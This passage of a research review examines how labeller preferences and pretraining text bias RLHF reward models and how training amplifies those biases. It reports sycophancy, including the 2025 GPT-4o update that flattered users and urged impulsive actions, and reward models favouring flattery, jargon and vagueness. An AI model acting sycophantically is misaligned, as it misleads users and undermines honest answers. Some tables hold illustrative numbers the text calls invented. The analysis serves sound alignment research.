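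Search Arena offers some indirect support for treating citations as a useful cue. Miroyan and colleagues compared a model with web search to the same model without it on an ordinary chat site, and hid the search model's citations. Users still preferred the search version when they wanted to look up a fact. Citations are therefore a sign of web search, which people value for reasons other than the citations themselves, though users' votes don't prove that the answers were more accurate.

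If labellers prefer cited answers because of a reasonable inference, that preference should disappear, and probably reverse, once they open a source and see that it doesn't support the claim. A prestige bias should leave some of the preference in place.

| Situation | Reasonable inference | Prestige bias |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller can't check the sources | prefers the answer with citations | prefers the answer with citations |
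| The labeller finds that a respected source is irrelevant | preference disappears or reverses | some preference remains |
| The labeller learns that someone added citations at random | preference disappears | preference for respected sources remains |
| Two sources are equally reliable, but one is more famous | no preference | prefers the famous source |

The researchers on SciArena behaved roughly as people making reasonable inferences would. Search Arena's public votes could reflect either reasonable inference or a habit of following prestige, because a user who never opened an irrelevant source had no reason to discount it. The arrowhead experiment is the best evidence that such a habit lasts. The quotations suggest, however, that people can ignore fame when they feel able to judge the content.

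Trusting a confident tone is also often reasonable between people, since someone who knows nothing about a subject usually struggles to talk about it fluently. The same rule is unreliable for language models. A person who cites twelve papers has normally had to find them, and one who bluffs may lose their reputation. A model can easily produce both references and a confident tone, and training on human choices rewards it for producing more of them whether or not the answer has improved.

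The effects in chatbot votes therefore most likely arise because people rely on cues that used to be dependable, with general impressions of quality adding to the effect. None of the studies of citations or tone isolates prestige bias in the strict sense. Reliance on cues and prestige bias produce the same preference data, but they may need different remedies. Making sources easier to check should correct a reasonable inference, whereas a true prestige bias might persist until labellers can no longer see whose work the answer cites.

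## How can a small bias in the labels become a large one in the model?

Adding more labellers does not remove a preference they share, because extra labels cancel only the errors that differ from person to person. Training can then enlarge the preference, because a trained model's probability of giving an answer grows exponentially with the answer's score. This enlargement follows from the mathematics of training, but the experiments that test it concern agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, not warnings or prestige.

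### Random error and shared bias

Suppose labellers compare two equally good answers about soap, and only one contains a warning. If they have no preference, each has a 50% chance of choosing the warning. The share who choose it will almost always be between 40% and 60% with 100 choices, and between 49% and 51% with 10,000. If each labeller instead has a 55% chance of choosing the warning, those ranges become 45% to 65% and 54% to 56%. Collecting more labels makes engineers more certain of the preference but doesn't remove it.

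Preferences that differ between people cancel out. If half the labellers choose the warning 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, the overall rate is 50%.

55% is realistic, though fairly high. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed helpfulness labels collected by Anthropic and found that a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6%.

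A bias can matter even when only some labellers have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work might make labellers favour emotionally validating answers. They have no measurements of this effect, but their arithmetic applies to any bias. If 20% of the labels come from affected people, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the share of labels favouring such answers rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits those labels exactly gives those answers a bonus of about 0.12.

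Labellers who work under the same conditions may also make similar mistakes, so that each extra person adds less information. A standard formula from survey research estimates the loss:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of labellers, n is the size of each group that shares conditions, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of labellers is about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this correlation leaves the average bias unchanged but makes it harder to measure. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14, so engineers could easily miss a bias of 3 points. They could also mistake the habits of one office or country for a general human preference. Checking whether labellers agree wouldn't help, since people with the same bias tend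 to agree.

### From a higher score to a more common answer

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens after a reward model has learned such a bonus. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false, but most of the derivation applies to any feature of an answer, including a warning.

Shapira and colleagues divide the penalty for drifting from the base model by β, so a larger β means a lighter penalty and more optimisation pressure. (In the formula for typicality bias, β was the weight of the penalty itself. A weight of 0.1 there corresponds to a β of 10 here.) As in that formula, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight that depends on its reward:

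π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Z is the average of exp(β r) over the base model's answers to that prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g be 1 if an answer contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the share of answers with a warning. In the trained model, that share is the base model's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's share gives:

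change in share = E[g exp(β r)] / Z − E[g] = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

E is an average and Cov a covariance, both over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with warnings tend to have larger weights than other answers, and in that case warnings become more common. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

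Here p is the share of the base model's answers that contain a warning, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. If the base model never gives a warning, p is zero and training against the reward can't introduce one. A feature that the base model almost always or almost never produces changes little unless the difference in weights is very large.

When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r. The change in share is then roughly β × p(1 − p) × the gap in average reward between answers with and without warnings. The direction of the change therefore depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

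Engineers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the model write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula:

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the ranking of the answers matters, not how far apart their scores are.

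### A worked example

Suppose 55% of choices favour the answer with a warning when the answers are otherwise equally good. As calculated earlier, that split gives a bonus of about 0.20. Suppose also that 20% of the base model's answers contain a warning, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.20β), which is about 2.7 when β is 5. The odds become 2.7 to 4, so the share of answers with a warning rises to 41%.

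The middle column of this table assumes that the answers differ in reward only because of the warning. The last column adds quality differences that are unrelated to warnings and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Share with warnings, equal quality | Share with warnings, varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% |
| Training, β = 1 | 23% | 23% |
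| Training, β = 5 | 41% | 41% |
| Training, β = 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Best of 4 | 59% | 23% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 26% |

If four answers are equally good and each has a 20% chance of containing a warning, best-of-4 returns a warning whenever at least one answer has one, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Even a bonus of 0.001 for warnings would produce this result, because any bonus breaks a tie. When quality varies, the best answer usually wins, and the bonus changes the outcome only when the top answers are close in quality.

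Training behaves differently in the table because the weights multiply. An answer of quality q with a warning has the weight exp(β q) × exp(0.20β). When quality is unrelated to warnings, the first factor has the same average for answers with and without warnings, so it cancels when the two groups are compared.

However, this holds only for a model that reaches the ideal result, and real training is unlikely to reach it when differences in quality are large. With β at 10, the ideal model's answers would average ten standard deviations above the base model's in quality, and training could almost never reinforce such an answer because the base model would almost never write one. If training followed the same formula but stopped once average quality had risen by two standard deviations, warnings would reach only about 27%. Large quality differences therefore probably limit the spread of a small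 bias in practice, though less reliably than they do in best-of-N.

Quality matters more directly if it differs between the groups. If answers with warnings score 0.3 lower on quality, they have an overall disadvantage of 0.1, and with β at 10 their share falls from 20% to about 8%. If they score 0.3 higher, their share rises to 97%, mostly because they are better answers. A sharp rise in warnings during training is therefore poor evidence of bias unless researchers also know how good the warnings were.

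Repeated training can compound the effect. Suppose engineers train with β at 5, then treat the result as the new base model and train again against the same reward. Each round multiplies the odds of a warning by 2.7, so the share of warnings reaches 65%, the same as after one round with β at 10. The penalty in the second round doesn't reverse the first round's shift, because it measures drift only from the new starting point.

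### Why a majority isn't always enough

A reward model learns how to score answers with warnings against those without from comparisons that contain one of each. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs, and summarise the labellers' bias as:

B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

Here P is the probability that labellers choose the answer with the warning. If the labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, B equals the gap in average reward. Weak optimisation then makes warnings more common exactly when B is positive.

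B can be negative even if labellers usually choose the warning, because B averages the logarithms of the odds, and a warning that almost always loses lowers that average much more than one that narrowly wins raises it. Suppose nine in ten warnings are sensible and beat a reassuring answer 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd, such as a claim that soap is deadly, and wins 1% of the time. Warnings then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, because each sensible warning contributes 0.41 to the average and each absurd one contributes −4.60.

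With these numbers, though, the reversal occurs only under the weakest pressure. Training soon makes the absurd warnings rare, and the sensible ones then spread. Any β above about 0.1 raises the total share of warnings, and a β of 5 raises it from 20% to 63%.

Strong pressure can also produce the opposite reversal. Suppose every answer with a warning scores 1, while 95% of the reassuring answers score 0 and the other 5% are superb and score 3. Warnings win 70% of comparisons and have a much higher average score. With β at 1, their share rises from 20% to 26%. With β at 2, it falls to 8%, because the few superb answers now have very large weights. To predict the effect of heavy training, researchers need to know which kinds of answer get the very highest scores, and they can't learn that from an average preference.

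Labellers' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. There B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores the favoured group 0.07 lower on average. They prove that the reward gap is at least:

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

In this formula, ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 20% and 80% and B is 0.20, the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward favours warnings once the average error reaches just over 3 percentage points, though it still may.

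Reward models may also exaggerate the preferences they learn from labels, but favouring a feature more often than labellers did doesn't prove that they do. In the training data that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined, labellers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Models tested on pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they used a list favoured the list 89.5% of the time. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so even one that had learned the labellers' preference for lists exactly would favour the list in every pair of equal quality.

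The same study's correlations are better evidence. Across five features, including jargon, length and vagueness, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people who judged the rewritten answers. One possible explanation for the difference is that labellers like a little jargon, and the reward model extends that preference to answers with far too much. But the people who judged the rewritten answers may have had different tastes from those who labelled the training data.

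### Tests on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They then scored the answers with open reward models trained on human comparisons.

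Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for models of very different sizes. This is a serious fault in a reward meant to encourage accuracy, although the scores still favoured correction on most prompts.

Research on the labels is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Such labels could teach a reward model to favour agreement on some topics and correction on others.

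Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt in the scores predicts behaviour. They had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction.

This result was partly inevitable, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the experiment also showed that a tilt measured on answers written to specific instructions predicted the outcome for answers that a second model wrote without those instructions. The researchers also compared two versions of that second model and found more sycophancy in the one trained by reinforcement learning. The tilt doesn't obviously explain this increase, since the scores favoured correction on most prompts.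 The score gaps may have been larger on the remaining prompts, or the model's training may have used a reward with a different tilt.

Style could explain some of the measured tilt. An answer written to support the user probably sounds more encouraging and less hesitant than one written to correct a mistake, and reward models tend to penalise hedging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or tone. Their experiments also start from reward models that were already trained, so they test how reward affects behaviour but not how labels affect reward.

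Agreement with the user is different from negativity, threat and prestige bias. It depends on what the particular user believes, so the same sentence can be sycophantic in one conversation and a correction in another. The formulas also apply to warnings, but the 30% to 40% figure does not, and nobody appears to have run the same tests on warnings.

### The GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how the balance between several rewards can matter. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

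The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This explanation fits the theory, because only the combined reward determines which answers spread. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.2 lower than correcting ones, and users' ratings score them 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, agreeing answers have a net disadvantage of 0.08. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, they have an advantage of 0.04. Neither signal has changed, but training now makes agreement more common. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

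OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the company's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reveal that training has made it sycophantic.

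The case is at best suggestive evidence of amplification. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also came from people judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect more bias in such ratings than in ratings from separate labellers.

### A comparison with evolution

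Biologists use a very similar formula for natural selection. The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is relative fitness, the factor by which a type becomes more or less common, scaled to average 1. Δz is the change in the trait from ancestors to their descendants. The covariance measures selection, and the second term measures transmission, the changes that occur as the trait is passed on. *The Price equation program* (2018) explains that if individuals either have a trait or lack it and always pass it on unchanged, the second term is zero and the change in the trait's frequency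 equals the covariance.

This applies to a chatbot if the base model's possible answers are the population, the presence of a warning is the trait, and exp(β r) / Z is fitness. The covariance is then the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived. In the worked example with β at 5, answers with warnings have a fitness of about 2.03 and the others about 0.74. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.03 − 0.74), or about 0.21, so the share of answers with warnings rises from 20% to 41%.

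The equations have different uses, however. The Price equation is true by definition and describes a change that has already happened. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it can't predict the next generation, because the covariance may be different. Engineers can use the training formula to make predictions because they choose β and can calculate the rewards in advance. Those predictions depend on the assumption that training reaches its ideal result, and the resemblance to evolution adds nothing to them.

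The comparison is also weaker for training than for best-of-N. *Price's equation made clear* cautions that not every covariance describes selection. In best-of-N, several answers compete and one is kept, whereas training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network and no answer leaves descendants. Frank shows that the same mathematics can describe an algorithm that updates a single set of numbers, but the traits are then those numbers, not the model's answers.

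The largest difference is in the transmission term. It is zero in the formula for training, because each answer keeps its wording and only its probability changes, but it can be large in human culture, because people alter what they pass on. Nettle notes that a transmission chain involves no selection, since every version of the story has exactly one successor. Transmission in this sense caused the loss of reassuring facts about triclosan along the chains of Moussaïd and colleagues, so the size of that loss can't be used to estimate the covariance that matters in training. Experiments in which people choose between finished texts are closer to training, and Nettle counts the choices of what to read in Eriksson and Coultas's study as selection.

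Selection and transmission can also work against each other. Nettle simulated a population in which singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some of the complexity. Songs became simpler over 20 generations even though selection favoured complex ones. Something similar could happen in a real chatbot if training on one kind of question changes its answers to another. A reward that favours warnings about soap might then fail to make them more common, because training on other topics had taught the model to give short answers.

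## Does the bias come from labellers or from the text the model learned first?

The bias probably comes from both, and the mix seems to depend on the feature. Reward models trained on identical comparisons rank words such as "love" and "freedom" differently if they started from different language models, so labels are not the only source of a reward model's preferences. But reward models favour lists about as often as people do, so labels may pass some preferences on to the model fairly accurately. Nobody appears to have separated the effects of labels and earlier text for negativity, threat or prestige bias.

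### Three routes into the reward

A preference for warnings can enter the reward through the labellers, the text the language model first learned from, or the answers the labellers choose between. Only the first route requires labellers to favour warnings when two answers are equally good.

Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model already pretrained on web pages, books and other text. People copied and quoted some of that text far more than the rest. If alarming claims about soap spread more readily than reassuring ones, a disproportionate share of the text about soap will be alarming. The model may then associate warnings with good answers about soap before engineers train it on any labels.

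The same text also affects how often the language model gives warnings before it is trained against the reward. In the previous section's example, a bonus of 0.20 with β at 5 raised the share of answers with warnings from 20% to 41%. If the base model had started at 35%, the same reward would have raised the share to 59%. Two companies could therefore use the same reward model and end up with chatbots that give warnings at noticeably different rates.

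The choice of which answers to compare can create a bonus that no labeller intended. Suppose labellers care only about thoroughness and pick the more thorough answer 80% of the time. If only one answer in each pair has a warning, and that answer is the more thorough one in 70% of pairs, warnings will win 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model that can't recognise thoroughness would then give warnings a bonus of about 0.49. If both answers to every question contain a warning, the labels contain no information about warnings, so the reward model will probably keep whatever tendency it started with.

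The two sources overlap. Labellers read many of the same web pages that the model learned from, so an alarming rumour could influence both. The model being trained also often writes the answers that labellers compare, so its pretraining text shapes what they can choose from. A reward model can therefore favour the same answers as its labellers without having learned that preference from them.

### ChatGPT in a transmission chain

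The most direct evidence of transmission biases in a language model comes from Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They repeated five experiments with ChatGPT that had first been run on people. In four of them, they asked it to "summarize this story making sure to make it shorter" and told it that it could omit information. They then gave it its summary with the same request, and repeated this with the second summary. They ran five separate three-step chains for each story.

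The coefficients in the table are differences in the share of content that ChatGPT retained. A coefficient of 0.117, for example, means a difference of 11.7 percentage points.

| Material | What ChatGPT favoured | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | details that fit gender stereotypes over details that don't | 0.058 |
| A young woman's flight | bad events over good ones | 0.117 |
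| The same flight | a bad reading of ambiguous events | 0.183 |
| A student's life | social over non-social information | 0.321 |
| Product reports | dangers over other facts | 0.523 |
| Product reports | other drawbacks over neutral facts | 0.070 |
| Two creation myths | negative, social and biologically impossible content over the rest | 0.076 |

All of these differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as the human results. The coefficients can't be used to rank the biases, though, because the materials and tasks differed.

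The largest one comes from Blaine and Boyer's task, in which ChatGPT had to cut eight statements about a product to three, one at a time. If the coefficients for dangers and for drawbacks both use neutral statements as the baseline, they imply that ChatGPT kept both dangers at practically every step. But ChatGPT was asked which statements were most important for a friend who wanted to buy the product and make a good decision. An adviser with no special interest in danger would also mention that a hair dye can burn the scalp before saying that it contains grapeseed oil.

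The result for social information has a similar problem. Mesoudi and colleagues passed each kind of text along separate chains, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield combined the texts into one story about a student called Nancy. It covers the dry weather in Colorado, a trip to the swimming pool, a missed lecture and an affair with a married professor that leaves Nancy pregnant. Anyone shortening the story would probably keep the affair and drop the weather. The affair accounted for most of the advantage of social information, whereas people in the original experiment retained everyday social interactions just as well as gossip.

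The story about the flight is better evidence of a bias, because a neighbour with a nasty cold matters no more to the plot than an upgrade to business class. The ambiguous events included a young man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. However, five chains with one story don't show how ChatGPT treats stories in general. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used so few chains because ChatGPT's summaries varied little in early tests. Given how little they varied, adding more stories would have been more informative than adding more chains.

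They also didn't test other wordings of the request. According to *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), stricter prompts reduce the distortion that builds up when language models repeatedly process their own output. A replication could use the design in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which describes 15-step chains that start from the same 20 texts under three sets of instructions, one of which doesn't require accuracy.

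The biases in ChatGPT's output were already visible in its first summary. People early in the chain in Kashima's experiment had sometimes favoured details that went against stereotypes, but ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the start. If this holds for other texts, a single summary of a news article could carry the bias.

### Had ChatGPT already learned from labellers?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text. They argue that a language model has no evolved mind, but its training text comes from people who have long preferred to retain and spread certain kinds of content. They mention human feedback only when they discuss GPT-4, a later model.

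But the experiments used the version of ChatGPT from 9 January 2023, and OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on human feedback before its launch the previous November. Human trainers wrote example conversations and ranked alternative replies, largely the same methods OpenAI had used for InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI described the 9 January version as an improvement to the existing model, in release notes quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023). The experiments therefore can't separate the influence of the text from that of the trainers.

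Trainers' preferences had at least some effect on ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI blamed the model's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A preference for bad news could have influenced the model in the same way, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it did. It is also plausible that the bias came from the text the model learned first, which could be tested by running the same stories through the model as it was before any human feedback.

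Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought most of the biases would probably persist in later models. Developers try to remove gender stereotypes, but few people would consider a preference for gossip or bad news harmful enough to remove.

### Newer models and good news

Later chain experiments found more drift towards neutral or positive text than towards bad news. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers used software to score each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) and for how positive its wording was, on a scale from −1 to 1.

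Toxicity soon fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when the models only had to rephrase, but the freer tasks led to more positive text. To estimate where the texts were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly would move every text toward the same value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor is 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after a second.

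Perez and colleagues also made a comparison that the ChatGPT experiments lacked, testing Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B before and after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning didn't clearly move the attractor for positivity or toxicity, though it seemed to strengthen the pull towards non-toxic text. This suggests that the positive tone comes at least partly from pretraining. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may have filtered the pretraining text, in which case that text reflects the developers' choices as well as what people like to pass on. But a comparison of only two pairs of models could easily miss a moderate effect of fine-tuning.

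Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains of 100 steps. They wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. At every step, the model had to share the important parts with another AI agent, and at the end, it had to share the result with a human reader. The table shows how many of the 100 chains for each emotion still expressed that emotion, as judged by a language model.

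| Emotion in the original post | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety survived a hundred retellings but often disappeared in the version for human readers, where 55% of the anxious posts and 37% of the angry ones became hopeful. Most of the disgusted posts had turned hopeful or anxious long before that.

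Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training Gemini to be helpful has taught it to treat "helpful" as "positive". This is plausible, and it would mean that labellers had pushed the model away from negativity. But pretraining text could teach the same habit, because Fay and colleagues found that people also tend to be more positive when they have a listener in front of them. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test a version of Gemini from before human feedback, so they can't separate the effects of labellers and pretraining text either.

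In a related experiment with Gemini, posts that announced the career change with great excitement became much flatter. One fell from 5.89 to 3.01 on a seven-point scale of positivity, where 4 is neutral. A preference for calm, moderate text would explain this better than a preference for cheerful text.

These findings are also compatible with the negativity bias in ChatGPT's summaries. The story about the flight contained both good and bad events, so ChatGPT had to choose between them. Each post about the new job had one dominant emotion, which gave Gemini little opportunity to favour good or bad news. A cheerful retelling can also preserve bad news, as in "The dye burned my scalp, but I've learned to test it first." Giving newer models the story about the flight would test more directly whether they have lost the bias.

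### The same labels with different starting points

Researchers can isolate the influence of pretraining by keeping the labels constant and changing the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after the earlier tests of one-word answers showed an unexpected difference between two reward models. One developer had trained both on the same preference data, but had built one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

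Psychologists distinguish between communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"), and agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"). Christian and colleagues gave ten public reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models were responding to the meaning of the question, not just favouring certain words. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

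Those ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

With a second collection, Christian and colleagues varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but largely overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons made little difference. They also cite work by Murthy and colleagues in which differences between base models narrowed during training but didn't disappear.

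There were two exceptions to the figure of 100,000. Reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model, favoured communion even more than those built from Gemma, and the gap between them and the others remained even with the most data. Two public reward models also differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method meant to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its other tendencies too.

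The number of comparisons needed probably depends on how many of them bear on the value in question. Few people ask a chatbot to choose between love and freedom, so ordinary labels may contain little information about either. Many people ask about health, so overriding a base model's tendency to give warnings might take far fewer comparisons. The training method could also matter. Christian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, which may leave more of the original model intact than full training would.

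To find the origin of the difference, they compared the language models themselves. Rearranging the training formula from the previous section gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to answer y, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 30%, the logarithm is about 1.1, and Llama behaves like a copy of Gemma trained to favour the word. Very improbable words can produce very large ratios, so the researchers dropped the scaling by β and weighted each logarithm by the word's average probability in the two models, which gives 0.22 in this example. By this measure, Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model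 size.

The models in those pairings had already been through fine-tuning, which could have included labellers' choices. But pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in agency and communion words. This is the best evidence that a reward model's preferences can start before human feedback. It doesn't identify the text responsible, and the models differ in more than their training text.

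Agency and communion aren't transmission biases. Communion words somewhat resemble social content, but a reward model that scores the word "love" highly won't necessarily score gossip highly. The method would still work for other biases. For example, it could compare how likely two pretrained models are to include a warning about the same soap.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

If the bias came only from labels, reward models should favour what people favour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lets us check this for five features, because it measures people's choices in the training data, other people's choices on controlled pairs, and reward models' choices on the same pairs.

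To make a controlled pair, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Both answers were rewrites, so any general damage from rewriting affected both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was used. The four reward models were all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

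| Feature | Training data | People on controlled pairs | Reward models on controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | chosen 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list | liked lists more than the training data suggested | chose lists about as often as people, and disagreed on about 15% of pairs |
| Jargon | chosen 54.4% of the time when only one answer had jargon | liked jargon less than the training data suggested | chose jargon much more often than people, and disagreed on over half |
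| Vagueness | similar link with choices as on controlled pairs | similar link with choices as in the training data | chose vague answers much more often than people, and disagreed on over half |
| Flattery | similar link with choices as on controlled pairs | chose flattery about half the time | chose flattery about as often as people, but disagreed on about 40% |

Length, the fifth feature, also produced substantial disagreement.

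Labellers' preferences can explain the result for lists. The training data favoured lists, and people favoured them even more when little else differed, perhaps because lists were then easier to notice.

The bias toward jargon looks more like a product of the answers labellers had to choose from. Technical answers in the training data may have won because they were more accurate or complete, and the reward models may have learned to score the jargon itself highly. People who saw the same content with and without jargon were less impressed by it. They also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than the original labellers.

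The labels can't easily explain the reward models' preference for vague answers, because people's choices had about the same relationship with vagueness in both datasets, and the reward models differed from people in both. The reward models may have inherited this preference from their base models. But vague answers also tend to touch on many aspects of a topic, so the reward models may have learned to reward broad coverage without penalising the lack of detail.

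The flattery result shows why similar averages can mislead. If people and reward models each chose between the two answers at random, they would disagree on 50% of pairs. They disagreed on about 40%, so the reward models had learned little about which flattering answers people like.

These explanations are tentative. With 100 pairs, a percentage can easily be off by ten points, and the training collection combines several datasets, so its choices don't represent a single group of labellers. The researchers also averaged the results over reward models built from Gemma and from Llama. Separate results would help, because a large difference between the two families would suggest that the bias comes from the base models.

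### An experiment to separate the routes

The best test would vary the base model, the labels and the answers independently. Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the text they learned from. Researchers could instead further train two copies of one pretrained model, one on a balanced set of health articles and the other on a set in which alarming articles are much more common. They would then build reward models from both copies.

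Experts would first rate the quality of a large pool of answers to health questions. To create the labels, the researchers would use the Bradley-Terry model to generate choices from those ratings, once with no preference for warnings and once with a bonus of 0.4 for any answer that contains one. They would also assemble two sets of answer pairs from the pool. The answer with a warning would be the better one in half of the pairs in one set and in 70% in the other.

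This design produces eight combinations, and the researchers would train several reward models for each to average out chance differences. All the reward models would then score 500 new pairs of answers, where the two answers differ only in whether they stress harm. The table shows invented results, given as the average score of the answers that stress harm minus the average score of the others.

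| Labels | Warning is the better answer in | Base model with balanced text | Base model with alarming text |
|---|---|---|---|
| no bonus | 50% of pairs | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| no bonus | 70% of pairs | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| bonus of 0.4 | 50% of pairs | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| bonus of 0.4 | 70% of pairs | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Averaged over the other conditions, the labels add about 0.34 to the lead, the choice of answers about 0.18 and the alarming text 0.10. The text adds 0.12 when there is no preference in the labels, compared with 0.08 when there is one. That would fit the idea that a reward model relies on its earlier associations when the labels give it little guidance.

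Varying the number of comparisons would provide another check. If Christian and colleagues' results apply to warnings, the influence of the text the model learned first should shrink as the number of comparisons grows from 10,000 to 100,000. The influence of the labels and the available answers should not shrink, because every new comparison repeats the same preference or imbalance.

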